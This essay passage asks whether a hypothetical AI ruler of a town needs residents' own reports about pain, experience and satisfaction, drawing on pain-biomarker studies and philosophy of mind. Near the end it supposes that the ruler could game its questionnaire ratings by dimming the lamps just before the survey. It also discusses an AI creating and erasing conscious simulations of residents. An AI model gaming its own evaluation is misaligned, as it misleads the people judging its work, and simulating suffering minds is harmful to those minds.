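### Pain that does not bother the patient

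In 1928 the psychiatrists Erwin Stengel and Paul Schilder discovered pain asymbolia, a very rare condition that strokes and brain tumours can cause. They and later researchers pinched patients, pricked them with pins, gave them electric shocks and put their hands in hot and cold water. The patients said that they felt pain but that it did not bother them, and they did not wince or pull away.

Bain concludes that unpleasantness is a separate ingredient, which ordinary pains have and these patients' pains lack. One alternative is that the patients felt no pain at all, but they had felt normal pains before their strokes, and they seemed sincere and able to understand the word. Another is that they had lost only the worry that pain brings, as may be true of people who say after a lobotomy that their chronic pain no longer troubles them. But lobotomy patients, unlike these patients, still react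 normally to pinpricks.

Some features of asymbolia do not fit this neatly. One patient recognised the horn of an approaching truck and did nothing to get out of its way. This suggests, as Colin Klein has proposed, that people with asymbolia have stopped caring about their bodies in some basic way. Bain thinks this could also explain why their pains are not unpleasant, if an unpleasant pain is one that presents bodily damage as bad for you. Frédérique de Vignemont challenges that explanation by pointing out that some people who feel that one of their limbs is not their own, and seem not to care what happens to it, can still have unpleasant pains in it.

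Langland-Hassan describes a patient with nearly the reverse condition, whom Ploner and colleagues reported in 1999. The patient could hardly locate or describe a painful stimulus, but he was clearly uncomfortable and wanted to avoid another. A ruler relying on a scanner that detected only the sensory side of pain would therefore overlook what was bad about his state, and would attribute suffering to a patient with asymbolia who had none. If the ruler cares about pain because it is bad for people, it has to find out whether the pain bothers them. It can normally learn this from "I am in pain," but only because the sensation and the distress normally occur together.

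### Other mistakes about pain

None of these cases suggests that people are often wrong about whether they are in pain. They are more likely to be wrong about other things they say about the pain. Langland-Hassan thinks infallibility is much more plausible for whether one is in pain than for what kind of pain it is. Someone might call a throbbing pain a burning one, for example. This could be a reason for wider doubt, since someone who confuses two kinds of pain might also confuse a sharp pain with an intense itch. Even then, she would know that something unpleasant was happening.

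It is harder to judge how intense a pain is than whether it hurts. When Ruth rates her headache as six out of ten, she has to compare it with other pains, some of which she only remembers or imagines, and then fit the result to somebody else's scale. She could be certain that it hurts and have no idea whether six is a more accurate rating than five.

Memory causes a different problem. If Ruth says on Friday that her head has hurt all week, she is no longer attending to Monday's headache, and a note she made on Monday evening may be better evidence than her recollection. The ruler could easily have a more accurate count of her headaches than she does if it had asked her every evening. She may also be wrong about the cause of the headaches, as the example of her new glasses showed.

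### Why a pain detector depends on reports

The ruler might hope to avoid all these difficulties by measuring pain in the brain. To do so it would need to know which patterns of brain activity go with pain, and there is a general argument that it could not learn this without trusting people's reports:

1. To show that a brain measure detects pain, researchers must know when the people they test are in pain.
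2. They know this from what those people report, or from other signs that they trust because the signs agree with reports.
3. If the reports were generally wrong, the researchers would therefore have no good reason to think that their measure detected pain.
4. A measure can show that reports are generally wrong only if there is good reason to think that it detects pain.

A brain measure therefore cannot by itself show that the reports it is based on are generally wrong. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has called the wider difficulty of checking introspection without a wholly independent standard "the problem of calibration".

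Premise 2 is the questionable one. Researchers also know how strong a stimulus they have applied, but they can't use that as their standard for pain, because people rate the same stimulus very differently. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's average ratings of the same laser pulse ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. A detector that tracked the strength of the laser would miss these differences.

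The conclusion has two limits. It concerns reports in general, so a measure that agreed with thousands of reports might still cast doubt on one that did not fit. And once the ruler had used Ruth's reports to help build a reliable detector, it might manage without them for some time.

The best reply to the argument is that a brain measure might begin by relying on reports and later become good enough to correct them wholesale, as happened with the thermometer and feelings of warmth. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Then they found that the instruments agreed with one another and gave steady readings in melting ice, and eventually they trusted the thermometer over the feeling. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, even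 though the water has a single temperature.

In *Is an objective brain measure of pain possible?*, a post for the International Association for the Study of Pain, pain researcher Stuart Derbyshire discusses how self-report compares with brain measurement. If a patient complains of feeling feverish and the thermometer shows a normal temperature, the doctor can conclude that the patient has no fever, but not that the patient doesn't *feel* feverish. Similarly, someone who reports back pain could still be in pain even though a scan might show that they lack the usual brain response. Thermometers could replace the feeling of warmth because people wanted to know the temperature of things and the feeling was only a sign of it, whereas with pain they want to know about the feeling itself.

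In the abstract of *Pain and the dangers of objectivity*, Derbyshire goes further and says that no brain measure could even in principle replace subjective measures as the gold standard, because it records objective physical changes, which are the wrong thing to measure. This is less convincing, because many philosophers and scientists think that feeling pain is a physical state of the brain, which a scanner could in principle measure. The calibration argument does not depend on that dispute, since even if pain is a brain state, researchers need people's reports to find out which one.

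The comparison with thermometers does support a more modest use for brain measures. Goldman holds that we can find out how reliable introspection is only by using it and then checking whether its results are consistent with one another and with other evidence. Maja Spener thinks each way of introspecting needs its own assessment, which makes this task more manageable. The ruler could build a detector from the reports we have least reason to doubt, those Ruth made while attending to strong, present pains, and then use it to check her memory of last week. The ruler would be correcting some of her reports on the authority of others, much as a person might correct her recollections from a diary.

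### The dispute over pain lie detectors

In 2006 Carl Koch, who had chronic pain after being burned at work, sued his employer, which accused him of faking. A neuroscientist testified that he could see Koch's pain on a brain scan, and the case settled for more than ten times the employer's first offer. Jan Vollert describes the case in *Pain shouldn't be judged with a lie detector test* (The Conversation, 2026) and asks what would have happened if the neuroscientist had said that Koch was faking.

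In *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, a comment published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues insist that self-report will always be the gold standard for measuring pain. They argue against the idea of a "pain lie detector". Explaining the comment, Vollert said that two studies, one in *Nature Neuroscience* and one in *Nature Medicine*, had seemed to promise a first step towards such a device.

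One of Vollert's objections is practical and does not depend on any theory of pain. Pain causes stress, so a brain pattern that accompanies pain will partly be a pattern of stress. Researchers develop their detectors on curious volunteers who have little to lose. The people who would face the detector in court or at a benefits office may have been disbelieved for years, and they know their income depends on the result. A measure could agree very well with reports in the laboratory and still be wrong in those settings. The same could happen in the town if Ruth knew the scan would decide whether she got her dark street back.

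Woo, who has long worked on such measures, replied in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*. Woo agrees that no biological test can prove or disprove another person's pain, but denies that this makes the research futile. Trials of painkillers rely heavily on self-reports, which patients' expectations can influence, and a second kind of evidence might help show what a drug is doing. Doctors and officials also tend to discount what some people say about their pain, especially those from marginalised groups, and a scan might help others believe them. Vollert worries about the same people, but expects machines to reproduce the prejudices of those who already doubt them.

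Woo also argues that words, like brain scans, only partially represent pain, and defenders of self-report should accept this. So calling self-report the gold standard means that no other measure has a better claim to be the standard, not that every report is accurate.

### How well the measures work

Zhang and colleagues assembled the largest body of evidence on differences between people. They used six datasets from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The 1,046 participants, in China, the United States and South Korea, had rated painful laser pulses, heat or pressure. Zhang and colleagues defined a person's "pain sensitivity" as their average rating, and trained a model to predict it from the brain's response.

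They trained the model on 199 people and tested it on another 200. Its predictions correlated at 0.50 with the ratings and explained about 24 per cent of the variance. Across tests, the correlations ran from about 0.20 to 0.56, with the highest in a small group of patients with lasting nerve pain after shingles. It is impressive that a model trained on laser pulses worked at all for pressure on other people in another country. Zhang and colleagues also found that it weakly predicted how much less pain people would report after a placebo, which is some evidence that the lower ratings were not just politeness.

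For a ruler, however, the errors matter more than the correlations. The ratings of the laser pulse had a standard deviation of 1.72 points. A model that explains 24 per cent of the variance leaves a typical error of 1.72 × √0.76, or about 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 from guessing the average for everyone. Zhang and colleagues raised the variance explained to 36 per cent by adding sensory tests and questionnaires on matters such as fear of pain, and much of that improvement came from asking people more questions.

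For *Predicting Individual Pain Sensitivity Using a Novel Cortical Biomarker Signature* (2025), Chowdhury, Bi and colleagues injected the jaws of 150 healthy people with a substance that causes pain for days or weeks. Participants rated their pain in a diary twice a day. A model then used the speed of a certain brain rhythm, and a change in how readily the brain's motor area activated the jaw muscle, to separate people with high pain from people with low pain. The test group had 50 people, but the analysis left out the 12 whose diaries did not place them clearly in either group. Among the remaining 38, the model correctly identified 21 of 24 people with high pain and 11 of 14 with low pain. The model sorts people into only two groups, which the researchers defined using the diaries.

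*Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (Tiemann, Bott and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for the ruler's purposes. It compares telling which of two people feels more pain with telling when one person feels more pain than usual, two tasks that are easy to confuse. In Munich, 161 healthy people each received 80 brief laser pulses on the back of the left hand and rated every pulse from 0 to 100, then repeated the session about four weeks later. Tiemann and colleagues recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, and looked for patterns that explained differences in ratings when the strength of the laser was the same.

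The pattern they found for differences between people explained 14 to 17 per cent of the variance, and it still worked when the same people came back. But it explained almost none of the variance among 111 people whom other researchers had tested in Beijing. The pattern for changes within a person from one pulse to the next explained only about 8 per cent of the variance in Munich, but about 13 per cent in Beijing. They could explain 25 to 27 per cent of the variance between a person's two sessions, but could not check this result in Beijing because participants there had only one session.

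The failure in Beijing has several possible explanations. The participants were about 21 on average, compared with 40 in Munich, and they received fewer than half as many pulses. The Beijing researchers had also adjusted the laser to each person, which may have removed some of the differences that the pattern was supposed to predict. The result does not refute Zhang and colleagues, because EEG is poor at detecting activity deep in the brain and fMRI is better. It shows that a measure can give consistent results when the same people are retested but still fail in new people.

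*Intensive longitudinal brain imaging reveals personalized signatures of chronic pain* (Lee and Woo, 2026) reports on two people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain. They had 23 and 28 fMRI sessions over more than half a year and rated their pain continuously during the scans. A separate model for each person tracked the rises and falls in that person's pain. Neither model worked for the other person, and the two models had none of their five most important brain regions in common. Four or five sessions would not have been enough to build either model. Two people are too few to generalise from, and Lee and Woo did not test whether the models were detecting pain or something that accompanies it, such as distress. But the result fits what Tiemann and colleagues found in a much larger group.

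### Comparing one resident's pain with another's

Suppose the ruler has one shade left and must give it to either Ruth, who rates her headaches at six, or her neighbour Martin, who rates his at four. Governments make decisions like this all the time, and self-reports are of limited help. Ruth knows that her head hurts, and she can probably tell that it hurts more tonight than last night. But she has never felt Martin's headaches, so she has no first-person authority to say that hers are worse.

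A brain scan would not settle the matter either. If the ruler used a model as good as Zhang and colleagues' to estimate the difference between two people's ratings, its typical error would be about 2.1 points, which is larger than the difference between Ruth's and Martin's ratings. More data might reduce that error, but more data of the same kind would not solve a second problem. When two people rate the same laser pulse differently, they may feel different amounts of pain, or they may feel the same amount and use the numbers differently. A model that learns to predict ratings will learn both kinds of difference together. It could predict perfectly that Ruth would say six and Martin four, and the ruler would still not know whose head hurt more.

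The ruler would do better at tracking each person separately. With enough scans and matching reports, it might be able to tell that Ruth's headaches had eased since it dimmed the lamp, though this would mostly confirm what she could have told it herself. The measure would be valuable for residents who cannot speak, if the ruler could find some way to calibrate it without such reports.

Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* describes experiments in which more than 300 volunteers said how much money they would accept to go through a pain again. The researchers found that these sums allowed more accurate comparisons between people than the usual scales, such as rating pain from one to ten. A sum of money has a shared meaning that "six" lacks, but it is not worth the same to everyone, so if Martin is poor he may accept less for a worse headache. The ruler knows what Martin earns and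 could try to correct for this, but it would still be starting from Martin's own answer about his pain.

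## Knowing what an experience is like

Suppose the ruler had a complete physical record of Ruth, down to every cell in her brain, and could predict everything she would ever say or do. According to two famous arguments, it might still not know what her headaches are like. If they succeed, premise 2 of the classical argument could be true even if the ruler were a perfect predictor, provided it needs that missing knowledge to govern well.

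### The bat and the colour scientist

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, starts from the idea that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats perceive the world by sonar. We can study how the sonar works, and we can imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells us only what it would be like for *us* to behave as bats do. In steps, the argument runs:

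1. Facts about what an experience is like involve a particular type of point of view.
2. Only someone who can take up that point of view, at least roughly, can form a conception of those facts.
3. Physical facts are open to anyone intelligent enough, whatever their own point of view.
4. So someone could understand every physical fact about a creature and have no conception of what its experiences are like.

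Nagel does not conclude that experiences are non-physical, only that nobody yet understands how they could be physical.

The argument gives Ruth only limited support, because Nagel says that the point of view is a type and does not belong to one individual. Anyone else who gets headaches can know fairly well what hers are like. The less the ruler resembles her, the less the ruler can know about them. A human mayor would have little difficulty, while an AI with no experiences, or very alien ones, would be in the position of the Martians whom Nagel imagines studying our brains. In an intermediate case, blind people who find objects by making clicks may be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. Nagel also hoped for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences to beings who could never have them. It would leave something out, but the ruler might learn from it that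 Ruth's pain comes in waves and is felt behind one eye.

Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, has an example closer to the ruler's situation. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else, because he sees two colours where other people see one red. Investigators could learn everything about his eyes, brain, history and behaviour without finding out what the extra colour looks like. Jackson's better-known example is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies colour vision through a black-and-white television:

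1. Before she leaves the room, Mary has all the physical information about colour vision.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like.
3. So she gains information that she did not have before.
4. So some information is not physical.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, "physical" in this argument covers causes, relations and functional roles as well as chemistry and anatomy. The ruler's complete record of Ruth would therefore leave out how her headaches feel, just as Mary's science left out what it is like to see red.

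As with acquaintance, Ruth can't convey the missing part by objecting, just as people outside the room couldn't teach Mary what red is like by describing it. So even if premise 2 is true of this knowledge, premise 3 is false of it, because objections don't convey it.

Jackson's original position weakens Ruth's case further. He held that qualia, the felt qualities of experiences, have no physical effects, so the way her headache feels makes no difference to what she says about it. He answered this sort of worry by pointing out that a report in one newspaper can be good evidence of a similar report in another, although neither caused the other, because the same event led to both. Ruth's words could likewise be evidence of her feeling if something in her brain caused both. But the ruler already has a record of her brain, so her words would add nothing to the ruler's evidence.

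### What Mary gains

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, rejects step 3 of Jackson's argument. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, does not know what it tastes like, and no lesson in physiology will teach them. Lewis thinks the first mouthful gives them abilities: to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict by imagining it whether they would want a second helping. He thinks it gives them no information, because it does not rule out any possibility that was open before. He compares them to a machine that stores facts and also makes a template of any pattern it is shown. If the machine has only a full description of a pattern, it has the information but lacks the ability to make the template.

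Schwarz warns in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that Lewis uses "information" in a special sense, and that most commentators have read too much into his denial. But that sense, in which information rules out possibilities, is the relevant one for the ruler, since that is how a report reduces uncertainty. On Lewis's view, Ruth does have an ability the ruler lacks, because she can imagine what a headache feels like. The ruler hardly needs this ability, since its main use in government would be to predict how people will react, which the ruler already does better by other means.

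Other physicalists allow that Mary learns something, but say she learns an old fact under a new concept. An astronomer may know the size of the morning star and later be surprised to learn the size of the evening star, although both are the planet Venus. Similarly, Mary already knew all about the brain state people are in when they see red. Now that she is in it herself, she can also think of it as "this".

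If so, Ruth has a way of thinking about her headache that the ruler lacks, though the ruler knows the same fact. Whether the ruler needs her concept depends on whether anyone could appreciate the badness of pain without it. A ruler that had never felt anything could know that people avoid a certain brain state, beg for it to stop and call it terrible. It might then know that the state is bad, or only that people treat it as bad. A well-meaning ruler could act on either kind of knowledge, but it would have more trouble deciding how much weight to give Ruth's headaches against the accidents the lamps prevent. It could not consult its own memories of pain, as a human mayor might, so it would have to rely on what Ruth and others say and choose.

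Jackson later gave up the knowledge argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that Mary's coming to know what red is like has a purely physical explanation. He holds that people's opinions should not go further than the best explanation of those opinions requires, so he now thinks that what she learns does not go beyond the physical facts. Anyone who knew enough of those facts could in principle deduce what red is like. It seems otherwise because experience provides information so quickly. Finding out whether a drug slows a disease means collecting evidence from many places, but a glance at a tomato gives Mary equally complicated information all at once, and she takes it for something simple and new. Jackson adds that she could know what red is like without having seen it if she had the right kind of false memory trace.

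A ruler with every physical fact and unlimited powers of deduction would then know everything Ruth knows. But Jackson gives no method for the deduction, and the ruler in the town has only purchases and bedtimes to work from. Ruth finds out in a moment what the ruler could establish only from a vast amount of data about her brain, so asking her is sensible even if it isn't the only possible way to find out.

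These three replies disagree about Mary, but on all of them the ruler might find out how bad a headache is for Ruth without being acquainted with the headache. That may be enough for a government, which mostly needs to know how good or bad its measures are for people. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that anyone can so easily separate knowing how good or bad an experience is from knowing what it is like.

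### Valuing an experience before having it

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that some experiences are impossible to value in advance. Standard decision theory tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Someone deciding whether to have a first child usually cares a great deal about what being a parent would be like for her. But she is in Mary's position, because nothing in her life resembles it closely enough. She can't give it a value, so she can't do the calculation. More cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, need values too. Listing "delightful" and "miserable" as separate outcomes doesn't help, because she would have to know how intense the delight or misery would be.

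Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it. Parenthood is often *personally* transformative as well, meaning it changes what a person most wants.

Objectors face this difficulty as well as rulers. Suppose the ruler offers to remove every street lamp and give the residents an implant that lets them find their way in the dark by sonar. Ruth may refuse, but she cannot base her refusal on knowing what the new sense is like. Her complaint about the lamps has a much firmer basis, since she has lived with them for weeks.

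Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. People who have never been tortured know that they would hate it. In another example, Mary reads about a fairground closet in which customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she can reasonably expect to value the experience too. If half of those who eat durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, she should be 50 per cent confident that she will enjoy it.

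Paul accepts something close to this in one imaginary case. If an exact physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign, you could make the calculation, even though you probably still wouldn't know what being a parent is like.

Dougherty and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least where many people have already had the experience. But their solution makes the ruler depend on first-person reports, since it would know that the closet was worth visiting because customers had said so. Dougherty and colleagues also mention learning from other people's behaviour, and the ruler could count how many customers came back. Return visits are evidence, but people also go back to cigarettes and slot machines that they no longer enjoy, so the ruler would still have reason to ask some of the customers.

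The ruler wouldn't have to hear from Ruth. With enough reports from similar people who already had the implant, its estimate of how much she would value sonar might be better than her own before she tried it. So the reply shows that a ruler needs reports from the governed in general, which is less than Ruth wants.

Reports from people who have changed can also mislead. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and recommend it. They are judging by vampires' preferences, which you don't share. Elizabeth Harman discusses a similar doubt about parents in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015). Parents are glad that their children exist, and may not realise that their gladness would be reasonable even if having children had made their own lives worse. Harman concludes that it is still generally reasonable to rely on what people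 say about the value of their lives.

That may be good advice for someone talking to friends, but it is riskier for a ruler that hands out the implants. By changing what people want, the ruler could make almost any measure popular with those who had undergone it. It would also need to listen to people who had not yet changed, even though they don't know what they are refusing.

### Simulating the resident

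A powerful enough ruler might try to do without reports altogether. It could build a detailed simulation of Ruth, run it through a winter under the white lamps and examine the results. Paul dismisses the perfect duplicate as science fiction, but this would come close to making one. It leads to a dilemma:

1. Either the simulation has experiences or it does not.
2. If it has none, the ruler learns what Ruth would say and do, but the gap that Nagel and Jackson describe remains.
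3. If it has experiences, it is a further subject with its own first-person authority, and the ruler has learned about the lamps by consulting a subject.
4. So in neither case has the ruler replaced a subject's knowledge with its own.

Some writers on AI take the possibility in step 3 seriously. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, argues that an AI trying to predict people as accurately as it can may build models detailed enough to be people. A model of Yudkowsky, if asked who it was, would give his name and claim to have experiences, for much the same reasons he would. It might be a person, though not the same person as Yudkowsky.

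Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious, and that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. They use "mind crime", a term they trace to Bostrom's 2014 book, for an AI's abuse of conscious beings it has created within its own mind. If they are right, a ruler that simulated a thousand winters to estimate how often Ruth would be miserable might cause hundreds of miserable winters to prevent one. *Mindcrime introduction* points out that an AI testing hypotheses about a person would also discard the ones that failed, and that erasing a conscious program would be murder.

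To avoid this, Yudkowsky wants what he calls a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for everything that is a person and either 1 or 0 for everything else. A 0 would guarantee that a model was not a person and was safe to run. A test that always returned 1 would meet the definition but be useless, and Yudkowsky admits he has only trivial ones. Without a better test, the ruler could not tell which half of the dilemma applied.

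The ruler also has some ways out of the dilemma. A simulation without experiences is a poor substitute for Ruth only if the ruler needs those experiences, and on Lewis's view it mostly doesn't. If the simulation always gave the answers Ruth would give, the ruler could learn from it how bad she would call the winter without anyone living through the winter. Bostrom and Shulman would probably doubt that a fully detailed simulation could lack experiences, since they think the right computation can produce them in silicon as well as in a brain.

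If the simulation does have experiences, the ruler has consulted someone other than Ruth. The ruler may have learned all it needs to know about her winter, in which case Ruth's own objection adds no information. The dilemma supports the claim that a ruler needs to hear from some subject, but that subject could be a simulated Ruth. The simulated Ruth would also have a complaint of her own, since the ruler gave her months of headaches as an experiment.

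Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, explains that an efficient predictor might never simulate one exact person, and might instead use probabilities spread over many possible versions. This could avoid creating anyone, but the site warns that such a model might be conscious too. *Mindcrime introduction* suggests designing AI systems that do not model human minds in great detail. A ruler built that way would be less likely to create suffering people by accident, but its models of the residents would be rougher, so it would have more to learn by asking them.

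## Satisfaction: how far people know whether they are content

Ruth says her evenings at home are no longer pleasant, and she rated them three out of ten on the town's questionnaire. The ruler expects the residents to be content. Whether these claims conflict depends on what each person means, because people use words like "content" and "satisfied" for several conditions, and someone can be right about one and wrong about another.

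### Four meanings of "I am satisfied"

A person who says "I am satisfied" may be describing a feeling she has as she speaks, such as the ease of sitting down after a day's work. Her statement is then false only if she does not have that feeling at that moment.

She may instead mean her mood over the past few weeks, which consists partly of what she is prone to feel. A review of Daniel Haybron's *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells his example of Tom, who is cheerful for most of a holiday after his divorce but twice bursts into tears for no apparent reason. If Tom said he had been content lately, he might be right about most of his feelings but wrong about his mood. A claim to be content in this sense is false if the person has been low, tense or easily upset for much of the period, even if she feels well when she makes it.

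People also say they were satisfied with something that is over. If Ruth says in April that the winter was fine, she is judging it from memory, and she is wrong if it was not fine while she was living through it.

Finally, she may be judging her life as a whole. Surveys often ask for this, as when the World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their life "as a whole these days", on a scale from 1 to 10. Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) divides mental states into those that involve pleasure, desire and reasoning, and such a judgement seems to belong with reasoning. It is harder to say what would make it false. She may not mean it, or she may have overlooked something that matters by her own standards. She may also believe something untrue about her life, such as that her friends are loyal.

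First-person authority is limited to the present, so it covers a person's current feeling and judgement but not how they felt last winter. It covers their mood only partly, because a mood stretches back over weeks.

### Moods that people fail to notice

Haybron argues that people can be badly wrong about how they feel. His best-known example, which Heathwood (2017) quotes in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, is a refrigerator that whines because of a bad bearing. After a while its owner stops noticing the noise. When the compressor cuts out, she realises how obnoxious the noise was and that it had been spoiling her experience all along. In *Do we know how happy we are?*, Haybron calls such errors "affective ignorance". He thinks moods are especially easy to miss and that widespread, serious mistakes about them are a genuine possibility, which is a weaker claim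 than that most people are wrong about their moods.

Jäger's *Affective Ignorance* (2009) supports Haybron with an experiment on office noise. People worked for three hours in a simulated office, some with low-intensity background noise. Those in the noisy office showed more bodily and behavioural signs of stress, but their answers about whether they felt bothered, worried, relaxed or tense did not differ from those of people in the quiet office. In an earlier study with a much shorter exposure, less experienced office workers had reported more stress when there was noise. Jäger suggests that the more experienced workers in the three-hour study had grown used to feeling bad and no longer noticed it.

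One could also object that the noise may have affected their bodies without making them feel any worse, in which case their answers were correct. Jäger answers a similar objection about people whom psychologists call repressors, who say they are rarely anxious but also claim to meet unrealistically high standards of conduct. When they watch footage of industrial accidents, their heart rate and other bodily signs change at least as much as other people's, yet they report little or no distress. Jäger points out that anxious people with the same bodily signs do report distress. This is fairly persuasive, but it relies on some people's reports to interpret other people's bodily signs, just as calibrating a pain detector relies on self-report.

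Heathwood accepts that the refrigerator's owner was having an unpleasant experience without knowing it, but says she was unaware of it only in a weak sense, because she noticed when it stopped. If she had not noticed even that, Heathwood would be tempted to say the noise had never been part of her experience. This suggests that the ruler could test for unnoticed discomfort by turning the lamps off for a week without announcing it and asking the residents whether their evenings had improved. The residents would still judge their own experience, but they would have something to compare it with. The test would work less well for strain that builds up over years and never suddenly stops.

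In all these cases people fail to report something bad, whereas Ruth does report something bad. The cases therefore give the ruler more reason to doubt the residents who say they are content than to doubt her. Even if everyone in town said they were satisfied, their answers would be weaker evidence for the ruler's forecast than they seem.

### Doubts about present feelings

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make gross mistakes even about their current experience, and even when they reflect on it calmly and carefully. He asks readers whether joy always feels the same, whether they feel it in the head or lower in the body, and whether an emotion feels like anything more than bodily arousal. Few people can answer these questions as easily as they could say how many wheels a car has.

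He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely checks whether he is, finds no anger and tells her so. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions, and that she reads his face better than he introspects.

Schwitzgebel suspects that people don't know whether they really enjoy Christmas or feel bad while washing up. The washing-up example is more of a problem for Ruth, because someone might sincerely complain about a chore she doesn't mind while doing it. Ruth resents the lamps, and she could have concluded from that that her evenings must be unpleasant, without paying much attention to the evenings themselves.

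One reply, from a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Schwitzgebel's later book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, is that introspection describes present feelings and does not generalise about them. The question of whether joy always feels the same covers many occasions, most of them long past. Ruth can know that she is miserable tonight even if she can't answer that question.

This reply doesn't deal with the anger over the dishes, which is a simple mistake about a present feeling. But Schwitzgebel presumably knows that his wife is right partly because he has often come to agree with her after cooling down. If so, his own later reports are part of the evidence that she reads him well.

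In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Declan Smithies grants, for the sake of argument, that introspective judgements are unreliable. He maintains that people are still privileged, because anyone who has an experience has a justification for believing that they have it, whether or not they use that justification. When people are wrong about their experience, they have formed their belief badly, and the experience itself has not misled them as a mirage would. Even if Smithies is right, this is of limited use to the ruler, because Ruth can only tell it what she believes, and she may not have used the justification she had. It does give the ruler a reason to ask her to pay attention and answer again.

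In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales models introspection on perception, where people judge strong signals more reliably than faint ones. That would explain why people can easily miss a faint background mood but are rarely wrong about severe pain. It also suggests that Ruth's three out of ten is better evidence that she is unhappy than a neighbour's change from seven to six is evidence that his evenings have become worse.

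Skidelsky (2014) thinks that people are probably reliable judges of their own happiness in general, but that we can know this only if we already have some measure of happiness that does not depend on their reports. The ruler might then ask why it should not use that measure instead. The measure may be too rough. A sundial can confirm that a watch is broadly right without being accurate enough to replace it, and what friends notice about a person's happiness may be similarly useful only as a check on what that person reports.

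### Endorsing one's own life

Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics*, holds that a person's well-being consists in authentic happiness. She must endorse the conditions of her life, or experience them as satisfying, and her response must be informed and autonomous. Her endorsement is therefore part of what it is for her life to go well. This makes it a poor description of judgements about life as a whole to say, as the discussion so far has, that a person reads off her satisfaction, well or badly. If Ruth found her life unsatisfying, and the ruler accepted that her view was informed and autonomous, the ruler could not then tell her that her life was going well.

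But Sumner's view gives authority only to *informed* endorsement. As *The Elements of Well-Being* observes, people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about almost everything except whether they feel satisfied. False beliefs can also make them dissatisfied. Suppose Ruth thinks the lamps will always be bright all night, when the town is about to start turning them off at eleven. She might judge differently if she knew, and the ruler might predict her informed judgement better than she could. Sumner's theory makes her response part of her well-being but doesn't make her the best predictor of that response. The obvious thing for the ruler to do would be to tell her about the new hours and ask her again.

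Haybron doubts that judgements about life as a whole can be relied on this much. An artist may be satisfied with her life and emotionally tormented. Most people have no settled attitude towards their lives, so their answers shift with the context, and some call themselves satisfied because they think they ought to be grateful. Haybron also argues that reason often does not determine which standard a person should use. Ruth is dissatisfied when she compares this winter with last winter but satisfied when she compares her life with her grandmother's, and neither answer need be mistaken. The ruler might predict which answer she would give on a particular day without discovering how satisfied she really was.

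Critics also object that Sumner leaves too much to the individual. In *Authentic Happiness*, Bognar (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Even if Sumner is right, Ruth could still be wrong about her mood last month or how she felt on a particular evening, because her endorsement doesn't determine either.

### Remembered pain and a stranger's report

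Memories and forecasts are easier to test than present feelings, because researchers can compare them with what people say during the experience. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman tested memories of pain in 154 patients who had a colonoscopy and 133 who had lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged how much there had been in total. According to Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds*, the colonoscopy patients rated their pain every 60 seconds. The later judgements correlated strongly with the pain patients had reported at the worst moment and in the last few minutes. The length of a colonoscopy had no effect on how much pain patients remembered.

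The same pattern appears outside hospitals. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which people continuously rated their feelings while watching films. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. The peak and final ratings predicted people's overall evaluations well, and the film's length did not improve the prediction.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier and colleagues, 2003), a later randomised trial, tested whether doctors could use this effect. For half of the 682 patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place briefly at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated their final pain at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others, and remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9.

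If someone asks for the *total* pain of a procedure, ignoring its duration is a mistake. It is less clearly a mistake if they ask how bad the procedure was, since people may reasonably care more about the worst part than about the sum. But a ruler that judged its success by what residents remembered could leave the lamps at full brightness all winter, dim them in the week before the questionnaire and collect better ratings. Only reports made during the winter would show how little had changed.

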